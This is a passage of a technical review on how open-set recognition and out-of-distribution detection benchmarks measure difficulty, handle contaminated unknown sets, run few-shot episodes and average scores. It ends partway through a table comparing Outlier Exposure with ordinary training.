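Because $D$ is the sum of a class's distances to all the known classes, a class can have a large $D$ and still be close to one of them. Suppose there are three known classes. Candidate A is 2, 12 and 12 steps away from them, and candidate B is 7 steps from each. A's total is 26 and B's is 21, so B counts as harder, even though A is only 2 steps from a known class.

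The bird test uses the nearest known class instead. CUB, a dataset of 200 species, has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species the designers took the 312 frequencies with which its photographs show these attributes, and scaled them into a vector $m$ of length one. The difficulty of an unknown species is its similarity to the most similar known species:

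$$\text{difficulty}(u) = \max_{k \in \text{known}} m_u \cdot m_k$$

With 100 known species, this ranking puts 32 unknown species in an easy bin, 34 in a medium bin and 34 in a hard bin. The designers tried a million random choices of the known species and kept the one that gave the hardest bins, so the bird test is deliberately harder than a typical random split.

An easy unknown aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no known aircraft. A medium one shares a manufacturer with a known aircraft but belongs to a different family, and a hard one is another variant of a known family, such as the A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. For cars, the hardest unknowns share their make, model and body type with a known car and differ only in year. Vaze and colleagues say the difficulty bins for cars were the most troublesome to define, because cars with similar names do not always look similar. They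 merge the medium bin into the hard one in their reported results.

### Scores on the easy and hard splits

The published results compare an ordinary classifier, which scores an image by its maximum logit, with ARPL+. ARPL+ learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents what lies outside the class, and scores an image by its largest distance from any of these points. The plus sign marks an improved training recipe. OSCR is the area under the open-set classification rate curve.

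| Dataset | Method | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | OSCR, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Maximum logit | 86.2 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.8 / 73.1 |
| | ARPL+ | 85.9 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 76.0 / 69.6 |
| Cars | Maximum logit | 97.1 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 92.2 / 81.1 |
| | ARPL+ | 96.9 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 92.8 / 82.3 |
| Aircraft | Maximum logit | 91.7 | 90.7 / 82.3 | 86.8 / 79.8 |
| | ARPL+ | 91.5 | 87.0 / 77.7 | 83.3 / 74.9 |
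| ImageNet | Maximum logit | 78.8 | 78.7 / 72.8 | 67.0 / 63.4 |
| | ARPL+ | 78.2 | 79.3 / 74.0 | 66.3 / 63.0 |

AUROC falls by 5.3 to 11.8 points from the easy split to the hard split, while the two methods never differ by more than 4.8 points on the same split. Neither method is consistently better. On ImageNet, ARPL+ has the higher AUROC, but the maximum logit has the higher OSCR because its classifier is slightly more accurate. Accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together.

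The ImageNet test gives the clearest evidence against openness as a measure of difficulty. Its easy and hard splits both have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so openness is 18% for each, yet AUROC is 5 to 6 points lower on the hard split. Vaze and colleagues also drew unknown classes at random. Increasing the number drawn from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

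The second comparison was almost certain to come out as it did. AUROC over a set of unknown classes is the average of the AUROCs for the separate classes, weighted by their numbers of images, and a larger random sample of classes from the same pool has the same expected average. The worst case does change with more classes, because a larger sample is more likely to include one that closely resembles a known class. The number of unknown classes therefore matters to an engineer worried about a single dangerous lookalike, even though it barely affects AUROC.

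### Ten thousand species

Two or three bins give only a rough idea of how difficulty grows with similarity. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, measured it in seven steps, using 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the citizen-science site iNaturalist. The known classes were 745 bird species in one experiment and 1,501 insect species in another. They measured an unknown species' distance in hops, the number of levels up the biological classification to the first group it shares with a known species. A new species in a known genus is one hop away, and a plant or fungus is seven hops from any bird. The group trained all its networks from scratch so that pretraining could not expose them to the unknown species.

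At one hop, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. AUROC generally rose with distance but fell from six hops to seven, where the unknowns are plants and fungi instead of other animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants look familiar because they appear in the backgrounds of many training photographs.

The best scoring rule also changed with the distance between known and unknown classes. The maximum logit worked best up to six hops, but at the largest distances a score based on disagreement among five separately trained networks did better. A benchmark with mostly distant unknown classes could therefore favor a different detector from one with close unknown classes, even if neither benchmark has an error.

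Lang and colleagues used the genus, family and order labels available for every species, adding outputs that predict these broader groups as well as the species. At one hop, AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.3% for birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% for insects, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points between training runs. They consider the effect small for close relatives and see more promise for distant ones.

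They then tried the opposite, penalising the network when the broader groups were easy to identify from its representation. The idea is that a new sparrow shares many features with known sparrows, so a network that relies on those features will mistake it for one of them. A network that has to rely on features specific to each species may avoid the mistake. With the penalty, AUROC at one hop reached 69.9% for birds, which beat the extra labels, and 76.6% for insects, which tied with them. The penalty also made detection of more distant classes consistently worse. With the disagreement score, neither kind of training helped at one hop. Hierarchical labels therefore give a modest gain that depends on the scoring rule and on how distant the new classes are.

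### Known objects among the unknowns

Even when a split separates known from unknown classes correctly, some images in the unknown set can still show objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test sets that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet-1K, and counted those that show an object from a known class.

| Test set | Images showing a known object |
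|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of 400, these figures have a margin of error of up to about five points either way. Some of the contamination comes from overlap between the class lists. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, for example, "rainbow lorikeet" is an unknown class, although the broader class "lorikeet" is known. The rest comes from known objects that happen to be in the picture, such as a plate in a photograph labelled "table knife". An image counts as contaminated even if the known object is only in the background.

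Contamination on this scale limits what a good detector can score. Suppose a detector ranks every clean unknown image below every known one, but treats unknown-class images that contain a known object like any other known image. If $p$ is the share of contaminated images, its AUROC is $1 - p/2$, because it ranks all the clean images correctly but does no better than chance on the contaminated ones. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, that gives 73.3% for the easy split and 79.2% for the hard one. This ideal detector would do worse on the easy split than on the hard one, and its easy-split score would be below the 78.7% that the maximum logit achieved. Part of that 78.7% must come from low scores for photographs that do contain known objects. The gap between the ImageNet splits is therefore an unreliable measure of how much semantic distance affects detection.

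Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of the contaminated images by removing them and testing again with a vision transformer, a type of image network. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had raised the error rate more for the Mahalanobis distance because it was the better detector and so more likely to recognise the known objects, which the benchmark counted as errors.

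They also released NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three of them inspected every image, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to help them remember the thousand known classes. Methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one pretrained vision transformer, the best method on the older sets was ViM, which combines the logits with information from the representation. On NINCO, the best was the Mahalanobis distance, and a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. Among networks scored by softmax, transformers that started from CLIP ranked highest on the older sets, but a convolutional network ranked above them on NINCO.

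NINCO has different classes as well as cleaner images, so these reversals cannot all be attributed to the cleaning. Tests on Species and Places before and after cleaning are better evidence about the effect of contamination, and they show wider gaps between methods more than changes in ranking.

### Removing the change of scenery

Most of NINCO's images come from iNaturalist and other sources outside ImageNet, which raises the worry about image statistics again. To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD with unknown images only from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same procedure as the training set. They removed every known class along with its ancestors and descendants in WordNet, and then everything below "organism", because WordNet's hierarchy is inconsistent for living things. They also dropped classes that might fall within a broad reading of a known one.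 Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones and 6 hours reviewing the images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants, so it cannot test the close relatives on which Lang and colleagues found detectors weakest. The 26 hours spent checking its images come to about three seconds per image, so some known objects probably remain in the backgrounds.

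Yang and colleagues compared scoring rules on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from another source, and averaged the AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks. ASH-B, one of the newer rules, simplifies the representation before computing a score.

| Scoring rule | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
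| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 |

ASH-B leads softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. Between the same two benchmarks, ViM's 4.3-point lead over softmax disappears, and the maximum logit's lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.7. The maximum logit gained those 0.7 points by giving higher scores to known images that the classifier had got wrong, not by detecting new classes better. It ranked the unknown images almost exactly where softmax did.

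Contamination cannot explain much of the difference, because OpenImage-O was among the cleanest sets in the count by Bitterwolf and colleagues. The two sets do contain different classes, however, so the table alone does not prove that the newer rules were detecting a change of source. Three further experiments make that reading more likely:

- Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, into groups at matched visual distances from the training images. At equal distance, energy, ViM and a rule called ReAct were better at flagging the renditions of known things than the photographs of unknown ones.
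- They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier's confidence stayed at 98%, but the share of unknown images that ViM ranked below the ostrich dropped from over 99% to 61.6%.
- They applied the detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and should score 50% on everything. On ImageNet-OOD they did. On heavily blurred photographs they scored above 50%, and on noisy ones below it.

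The last result is directly relevant to the older objection about image statistics. An untrained network would get a respectable AUROC on a test set with enough blur.

The ranking of scoring rules depends on the network as well as the split. The Mahalanobis distance came first on NINCO only with certain pretrained transformers. With a ResNet-50 that lacked such pretraining, its mean AUROC on NINCO was 75.8%, below the 81.5% of softmax, which is consistent with its low score on ImageNet-OOD.

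### Whether taxonomic distance measures difficulty

Detection generally became easier with distance over the first six hops of the biological tree, so taxonomy is at least a rough guide. WordNet's tree is less reliable. In it, "herbivore" is not an ancestor of "cattle", and "police dog" is neither above nor below "German shepherd", although most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart because one is equipment and the other a person, but nearly every photograph of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. Lang and colleagues chose not to use ImageNet in their study partly because its classes sit at irregular depths in the tree.

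Even with a perfect tree, benchmark designers would still have to choose which distance to use. On NINCO, the strongest detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known, mostly as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, mostly as bagels. One similar class among a thousand known classes is enough to cause the error, and the other 999 have little effect on it. This favours the nearest-class rule of the bird test over the summed distance of the ImageNet test.

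Designers can also measure difficulty by appearance, but this requires a network. ImageNet-O contains images to which a particular ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so the set is hard for softmax scores on that network and perhaps less so for others. Yang and colleagues used visual distances from a network trained without labels on a separate collection, so the result is tied less closely to the detectors under test. Attributes labelled by people, as in CUB, remove the need for a network, but few datasets have them.

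### Where scores stand

Researchers use the cleaner sets alongside the older ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the cleaner NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its datasets, as well as the older ImageNet-O. A fifth of ImageNet-O's images show objects from known classes.

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four representation-training methods on the fine-grained half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They tested each method with and without their own refinement, using four scoring rules. Their best AUROCs on the hard split were 72.6% for birds, 78.0% for aircraft and 81.6% for cars, compared with 68.4%, 75.1% and 79.5% for ordinary softmax training.

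All three of the best figures are lower than the 79.3%, 82.3% and 82.2% that the plain maximum logit scored in 2022. This does not mean the field has gone backwards, because the networks were trained differently. The 2022 networks started from self-supervised pretraining and the 2026 ones from supervised pretraining, both on photographs of places, and the training recipes also differ. Closed-set accuracy on birds was 86.2% in the earlier work and about 77% in the later work. Two papers' scores are therefore not comparable just because they use the same class split, and progress can be seen only within a paper that trains every method in the same way.

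The gains in *SmoothOperator* are small. The refinement's improvement of "up to 4.7%" is a relative gain in OSCR, equal to about 3 percentage points, and the largest gain in AUROC is about 2.5 points. On the hard bird split, the strongest method's AUROC rose from 72.2% to 72.6%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points over three runs.

Which scoring rule looks best still depends on whether the unknown classes are easy or hard. With that method and the refinement, a recent rule called PostMax scored 86.7% to softmax's 84.6% on the easy aircraft split, but 75.9% to softmax's 77.9% on the hard one. The same reversal occurs on the bird splits.

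## How few-shot open-set tests are run and scored

In most of the open-set tests described so far, a network trains on many labelled images of each known class. A few-shot test provides only one or five per class, and is repeated with new sets of known classes. Liu, Kang and colleagues introduced the protocol that later work on images mostly follows in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020). They argued that a system with few examples is just as likely to encounter unknown classes as one trained on millions of images, but has less information for detecting them.

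### One episode from start to finish

The usual dataset is miniImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small photographs each. Researchers train the network on 64 of these classes, tune its settings on another 16 and test it on the last 20. The network therefore has no labelled training images of any test class, and "known" means only that the class appears in the support set.

Each episode starts with a random draw of five test classes to serve as the known classes. The method gets one labelled photograph of each known class in a one-shot episode, or five in a five-shot episode. A second draw picks five unknown classes from the other 15 test classes. The query set contains 15 new photographs from each of the ten classes, for a total of 75 known and 75 unknown queries.

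The method gives every query a detection score and assigns it to one of the five known classes. Closed-set accuracy is the share of known queries assigned to the right class. The scores give one AUROC per episode, the share of the 75 × 75 = 5,625 known-unknown pairs that the method ranks correctly. Researchers report the mean of both measures over 600 episodes. Many also use tieredImageNet, a larger dataset with 160 test classes.

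Most methods train the network on similar episodes, in which both the known classes and the stand-in unknowns come from the 64 training classes. A class can be known in one episode and unknown in the next, so the network can't just memorise which classes to reject.

Two AUROCs are comparable only if the episodes have the same number of known classes. When Liu and colleagues increased that number from five to ten in one-shot episodes, AUROC rose from 61.66% to 74.97%, even though accuracy fell from 58.31% to 41.90%. AUROC hardly changed when they varied the number of unknown classes from one to ten and kept the total number of unknown queries the same.

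### How the methods score a query

Most of the methods build on ProtoNet, a few-shot classifier from 2017. It averages the representations of each class's support images into a "prototype" and assigns a query to the class with the nearest prototype. A softmax over the negative distances turns them into probabilities, and the largest probability can serve as a detection score. The softmax depends only on the differences between distances, so a query far from every prototype can get the same score as one close to its own class's prototype.

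PEELER, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, keeps the largest probability as its score but trains the network differently. For each stand-in unknown $x$ in a training episode, it adds the loss

$$L_o(x) = \sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

where $k$ runs over the known classes. The loss is lowest when all five have a probability of 1/5, so training discourages a clear winner for unknown inputs. PEELER also replaces the Euclidean distance with a Mahalanobis distance that has separate variances for each class. A single support image has no variance to measure, so an extra learned function predicts these values from the image. In one-shot episodes, the loss alone raised AUROC from 58.94% to 60.94%. The new distance alone left it at 58.66%, and the two together gave 61.66%.

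Jeong, Choi and Kim (2021), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency*, dropped the softmax. Their method, SnaTCHer, tests whether a query can take the place of a prototype. It uses a transformation $T$ that adjusts the five prototypes together to make the classes easier to tell apart. For each query, SnaTCHer

1. finds the class whose transformed prototype is nearest;
2. replaces that class's prototype with the query's representation, which turns the original set $P$ into a new set $P^q$;
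3. transforms both sets and adds up the distances between matching members.

With the sign reversed so that a higher score means a more familiar input, the score is

$$s(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} d\big(T(P^q)_k,\; T(P)_k\big)$$

Substituting a query for the class prototype should change little if the query belongs to the class, but a poor substitute can shift the other four prototypes as well.

If $T$ leaves the prototypes unchanged, only the replaced member differs, and the score is the distance from the query to the nearest prototype. In one-shot episodes on tieredImageNet, Jeong and colleagues scored queries in two ways with the same ProtoNet network. Softmax probability gave an AUROC of 60.73%, and distance to the nearest prototype gave 72.40%. The best version of SnaTCHer reached 74.95%. Scoring ProtoNet by distance therefore cuts SnaTCHer's lead from 14.22 points to 2.55, but later papers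 often copy only the 60.73% into their tables.

In *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition*, Huang, Ma and colleagues use a small network to generate a "negative" prototype from the five class prototypes. The negative prototype represents everything outside those classes. The method accepts a query if it is more similar to at least one class prototype than to the negative one, so the threshold adapts to the known classes in each episode. The best version generates five negative prototypes, compares the query with the most similar of them, and also uses the names of the known classes.

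PEELER, SnaTCHer and the negative prototypes all judge one query at a time. OSLO, which Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues proposed in *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, judges all 150 together. It gives query $i$ a weight $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be known, and a set of shares $z_{ik}$ that divide it among the known classes. Starting from the support images, OSLO repeats three updates:

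$$\xi_i = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_\xi}\sum_k z_{ik}\log p(x_i,k)\Big)$$

$$z_{ik} \propto p(x_i,k)^{\,\xi_i/\lambda_z}$$

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_i \xi_i z_{ik}\, h(x_i)}{\sum_i \xi_i z_{ik}}$$

Here $p(x_i,k)$ shrinks as the query gets farther from the class centre $\mu_k$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the two $\lambda$s are fixed settings. The first update gives a low weight to queries far from every centre. The second divides each query among the classes, more evenly if its weight is low. The third moves each centre to the weighted average of its members, so likely unknowns barely affect it. Support images keep a weight of 1 and their true label. The final $\xi_i$ is the detection score.

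On miniImageNet, the repeated updates raised OSLO's one-shot AUROC from 71.76% to 74.92%. Most of this gain depends on a large batch of queries. With only one query per known class and five queries from unknown classes, OSLO performed similarly to a simple nearest-neighbour detector. It could therefore help sort a whole photo album but would add little to a diagnostic tool that receives one scan at a time.

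### What the published scores compare

Song, Zhang and Lin (2022), in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns*, took their stand-in unknowns from the support images themselves. Their method finds the parts of each photograph that the classifier relies on, treats the rest as background, and trains one or more extra classes on the background. A query that resembles these extra classes more than the known ones is probably unknown. Their table includes these one-shot results on miniImageNet:

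| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 51.81% |
| PEELER | 60.57% |
| SnaTCHer | 68.27% |
| Song and colleagues' own baseline | 70.22% |
| Song and colleagues' method | 71.41% |

Song and colleagues report a gain of 3.14 points over SnaTCHer, which they call the state of the art. Their own baseline, which has no background classes, beat SnaTCHer by 1.95 points, so adding those classes contributed only 1.19. The baseline's lead may come from its pretraining, which included mixed images and a self-supervised task. The table also lists only one of SnaTCHer's three versions. Another had scored 70.17%, which reduces the full method's lead to 1.24 points.

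The comparison on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, is even less fair. Song and colleagues report 76.05% for their method against 64.55% for SnaTCHer, a gain of 11.5 points. They trained on 100 of the species and tested on 50 others, but the SnaTCHer figure matches one that Jeong and colleagues obtained with a network trained on tieredImageNet and tested on 100 species. Song and colleagues' baseline is a better comparison. It scored 68.43%, which reduces the gain to 7.6 points. That is still much larger than the gain on miniImageNet, so the background classes seem to help with birds.

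Results for older methods also vary between papers. OpenMax, a 2016 open-set method that adjusts a classifier's outputs to allow for an unknown class, had a one-shot AUROC of 62.64% in tests by Jeong and colleagues and 71.34% in tests by Boudiaf and colleagues. Both groups used the same dataset and type of network, but Boudiaf and colleagues first centred all the representations and scaled them to the same length, which they found helped every method. The 8.7-point difference is larger than the gap between their OpenMax result and that of any newer method in the next table.

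| Method | One-shot AUROC | Five-shot AUROC | Extra information at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 70.86% | 76.22% | Average representation of the training images |
| SnaTCHer, TaskNorm version | 70.17% | 76.66% | None |
| Negative prototypes, best version | 72.85% | 82.07% | Class names and prototypes of the training classes |
| GEL | 73.70% | 82.29% | None |
| OAL-OFL | 73.88% | 83.13% | Training images as stand-in unknowns |
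| OSLO | 74.92% | 82.59% | The other 149 queries |

GEL (2023) combines a score for the whole image with one for local details. *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents OAL-OFL, which adapts the whole network to each new episode with 300 further training steps. Images from the original training classes serve as unknowns during these steps. A version without those images scored 72.21% in one-shot episodes.

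The nearest-neighbour detector needs no special training for unknowns, yet it is only about three points behind GEL and OAL-OFL in one-shot episodes. With five examples per class, the gap grows to six or seven points and the order of the top methods changes. Boudiaf and colleagues also tried one-shot detection on aircraft, birds and fungi with a network trained on tieredImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector was slightly better than SnaTCHer and OpenMax on average across these three tests and the two standard datasets.

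Kim and colleagues observed that results had stopped improving after GEL, and attributed this largely to a trade-off between AUROC and closed-set accuracy. In the one-shot test, their own method, OAL-OFL, improved on GEL by only 0.18 points in AUROC but by 1.52 points in accuracy, so most of its gain was in classifying examples from the known classes.

### How much of a gain could be chance

A query set of 150 photographs gives only a rough estimate of AUROC. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. With $n$ known and $n$ unknown queries and an AUROC of $A$, the formula is

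$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A) + (n-1)\,(Q_1 + Q_2 - 2A^2)}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For $A = 0.70$ and $n = 75$, the standard error is 0.043, or 4.3 points. The luck of which photographs are drawn could therefore easily put the AUROC of a single episode anywhere from 62% to 78%.

Averaging 600 episodes reduces this error by a factor of $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24, to 0.17 points. If this were the only source of variation, a 95% interval would be about ±0.34 points. The published intervals are wider. The SnaTCHer version with an AUROC of 68.27% has an interval of ±0.96, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between episodes. Removing the 4.3 points due to query sampling leaves about 11 points from other sources (variances subtract, so 12² − 4.3² ≈ 11²).

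Those 11 points must come from the draw of classes and support images. An episode is hard if its five classes look alike or if the only example of a class is an odd photograph. If the episodes' AUROCs are roughly normally distributed, about one in six is below 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detector may therefore do much better or worse on a particular set of classes than the mean suggests.

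The interval also doesn't show how much the result would change with different classes, because all 600 episodes draw from the same 20. Each class is known in about 150 episodes and unknown in about 150, and a given class is known while another given class is unknown in about 40. The episodes probably all have different splits, since there are more than 46 million ways to choose five known and five unknown classes from 20. Running 6,000 episodes would narrow the interval from ±0.96 to ±0.30 without adding any new classes.

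If AUROC varies between unknown classes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean over 20 randomly chosen classes has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2 points, however many episodes researchers run. The 10-point figure is an assumption, but the variation between class splits on TinyImageNet suggests that the choice of classes does affect AUROC. Resampling the 20 classes instead of the episodes would give an interval that reflects this variation and would require no further training.

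Comparisons between methods are safer than single scores, because both methods are tested on the same 20 classes and a hard class lowers both results. One method's lead may not hold for other classes, but testing on a second dataset helps show whether it does. Song and colleagues' method beat their baseline by 1.19 points on miniImageNet, 2.37 on tieredImageNet and over 7 on birds, so the improvement probably isn't due to the particular 20 classes used. OAL-OFL's one-shot lead over GEL was 0.18 points on miniImageNet and 0.02 on tieredImageNet. Each score has an interval of ±0.6 to ±0.8, so the two methods are tied.

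### When the right threshold changes between episodes

Calculating AUROC separately for each episode can also hide the lack of a threshold that works across episodes. Suppose the known queries in one episode score 10 and 9, and the unknown ones 8 and 7. In the next episode, the known queries score 6 and 5, and the unknown ones 4 and 3. Each episode has an AUROC of 1, so the average is also 1, but no single threshold separates known from unknown queries in both. A threshold of 8.5 rejects every known query in the second episode, and one of 4.5 accepts every unknown query in the first.

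Pooling the scores before calculating AUROC reveals the drift. The four known and four unknown queries make 16 known-unknown pairs. The known queries with scores of 10 and 9 score higher than all four unknowns, but those with 6 and 5 score higher than only two each. The pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

Which number is more useful depends on whether the user can set a new threshold for each set of classes. This is difficult in a one-shot setting because the only labelled image of each class is already used as its prototype. Even five images per class, 25 in total, are too few to reliably estimate the threshold that would accept 95% of known inputs. The user would probably have to reuse a threshold from earlier tasks, in which case the pooled AUROC is closer to the performance they would see.

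Huang and colleagues found this kind of drift in practice. They combined PEELER's training with another few-shot classifier, simulated 45,000 episodes and found that the best threshold for each episode varied widely between 0 and 1. They also measured F1, which combines precision and recall, at fixed thresholds, averaging it over the known classes and the unknown group. F1 was 45.34 at a threshold of 0.5 and 30.95 at 0.9. Negative prototypes reached 48.19 without class names and 50.10 with them.

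A well-chosen fixed threshold therefore scored only about three F1 points below the adaptive method without class names. Some of that difference may come from better classification, because F1 also counts mistakes between known classes. The drift is real, but in this experiment a badly chosen threshold lowered F1 far more than using the same threshold for every episode.

Jeong and colleagues use a histogram of scores from 600 episodes to show that SnaTCHer separates known from unknown queries. Before plotting, they divided each score by the largest score in its episode. This removes differences in scale between episodes, so the histogram shows separation within episodes better than it shows how well one threshold would work for all of them.

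*A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) adapts five datasets of human actions, with 10 to 25 test classes each. Each test item pairs a support set of five actions with one query video. AUROC measures how well the scores, pooled across all the support sets, separate known from unknown videos. The benchmark also reports how often a detector correctly accepts or rejects a video at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Half of the query videos are unknown, so a detector that accepts every video would be right 50% of the time.

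Berti and colleagues compared four detectors. The first uses the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary few-shot classifier. The second trains the classifier to give stand-in unknowns equal probabilities for all classes, much like PEELER's loss. The third adds a learned "garbage" prototype for unknowns. The fourth, FR-Disc, gives a small network the difference between the query's representation and that of the closest known class, and trains it to judge whether they match. These are the results for one video classifier, STRM, with five examples per class:

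| Detector | UCF101: AUROC | UCF101: right at 0.5 | NTURGBD: AUROC | NTURGBD: right at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.79% | 51.20% | 74.69% | 50.85% |
| Equal-probability training | 90.35% | 75.71% | 85.74% | 75.80% |
| Garbage prototype | 93.35% | 63.21% | 80.27% | 59.29% |
| FR-Disc | 93.60% | 63.47% | 92.27% | 80.76% |

On UCF101, softmax has a good AUROC, but its decisions are barely better than accepting every video because the threshold is in the wrong place. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a well-placed threshold would give about 79% correct decisions here. FR-Disc has the highest AUROC on UCF101, yet equal-probability training gets 12 percentage points more decisions right at a threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold on validation videos might well put FR-Disc ahead on correct decisions.

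With SAFSAR, the stronger of the benchmark's two classifiers, FR-Disc had the highest AUROC on all five datasets. In one-shot tests, it led softmax by 0.6 to 6.7 points, but softmax was the only detector trained without stand-in unknowns. Its lead over equal-probability training, which did use them, was 0.01 to 2.9 points. Berti and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. The smallest dataset, HMDB51, has only ten test classes, so once five are known, the unknowns always come from the other five.

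### The other meaning of "few-shot"

Papers that adapt CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, also report "few-shot OOD detection", but they usually run a very different test. In that test, the known classes are always the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Researchers tune CLIP on a few labelled images of each class, often between one and 16, and then test whether it can tell new ImageNet photographs from those in other datasets, such as Places or Textures. With 16 images per class, they use 16,000 labelled images, compared with 25 in a five-shot episode on miniImageNet.

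The usual technique is prompt tuning. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces some of the words with vectors learned from the labelled images and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. As in the episode tests, the labelled images contain no unknown classes, so researchers need substitutes. LoCoOp, a 2023 method, uses the parts of each training image that don't resemble its labelled class, much as Song and colleagues use backgrounds. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World*, a 2024 survey by Xue, An and colleagues, describes a related method called ID-like prompts. This method crops the training images at random, uses CLIP to select crops that can serve as outliers, and learns extra prompts to match them.

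Having few labels limits CLIP-based methods less than it limits miniImageNet methods, because CLIP's training data probably already included many of the known and "unknown" objects. A miniImageNet network is trained on 64 classes and then has to learn each new class from a single photograph.

A CLIP test also produces one AUROC for each unknown dataset instead of an average over episodes. It scores all images against the same 1,000 classes, so no thresholds have to be carried from one set of known classes to another. Sampling error is small with thousands of test images, but the result still depends on which few images were used for tuning and which datasets represent unknown classes.

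Taking the unknown classes from another dataset can also make the task much easier. Jeong and colleagues tested SnaTCHer within the episode protocol, using known classes from tieredImageNet. Its one-shot AUROC was 74.28% when the unknown classes also came from tieredImageNet and 83.22% when they were birds from CUB, with the same network and number of labelled examples. Comparing an AUROC of 90% from a CLIP paper with one of 74% from a miniImageNet paper therefore does not show which method learns better from a few examples.

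## Why an average across benchmarks can mislead

SnaTCHer's AUROC differed by nine points depending on which dataset supplied the unknown classes. Most papers therefore test a detector on several datasets and report the mean, or suite average. Papers often present the method with the highest suite average as the best.

### What the average assumes

For $D$ datasets with AUROCs $A_1, \dots, A_D$, the suite average is

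$$\bar{A} = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d A_d, \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{D}$$

If one network with one set of known classes is tested on all the unknown datasets, the average AUROC equals its AUROC on a mixture of unknowns drawn equally from each dataset. An engineer who expects that mixture can use the average as it is.

An average across benchmarks gives each dataset equal weight, but few users expect to encounter the datasets in equal proportions. The average is therefore useful only if the datasets represent the intended use and the number of datasets of each kind gives sensible weights. A collection that appears in two versions counts twice, even if its images are not twice as likely to appear in use.

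Averaging also gives a one-point AUROC gain the same weight on every dataset, although the benefit of that gain generally differs. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, raising AUROC from 98% to 99% cuts FPR95 from about 10% to 5%. Raising it from 60% to 61% cuts FPR95 only from 90.1% to 89.4%, a reduction about one-eighth as large.

### Nine wins and one collapse

Wang and colleagues tested methods on six OOD datasets and four open-set tests, and averaged all ten AUROCs. One of their training methods was Outlier Exposure, which shows the network extra images from outside the known classes and trains it to give every class equal probability on them. Their scoring rules included GradNorm, which compares the softmax output with equal probabilities and measures the size of the resulting gradient. The table compares Outlier Exposure scored by GradNorm with ordinary training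 scored by the maximum logit.

| Test | Outlier Exposure, GradNorm | Ordinary training, maximum logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.95 | 94.49 | +5.46 |
| Textures | 99.71 | 91.54 | +8.17 |
| LSUN, cropped | 99.83 | 96.94 | +2.89 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.46 | 96.13 | +3.33 |
| iSUN | 99.42 | 95.52 | +3.90 |
| Places365 | 97.93 | 91.64 | +6.29 |
| **Mean of six OOD datasets** | 99.38 | 94.38 | +5.0 |
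| CIFAR-10 split | 96.57 | 92.54 | +4.03 |
| CIFAR+10 | 99.26 | 95.62 | +3.64 |
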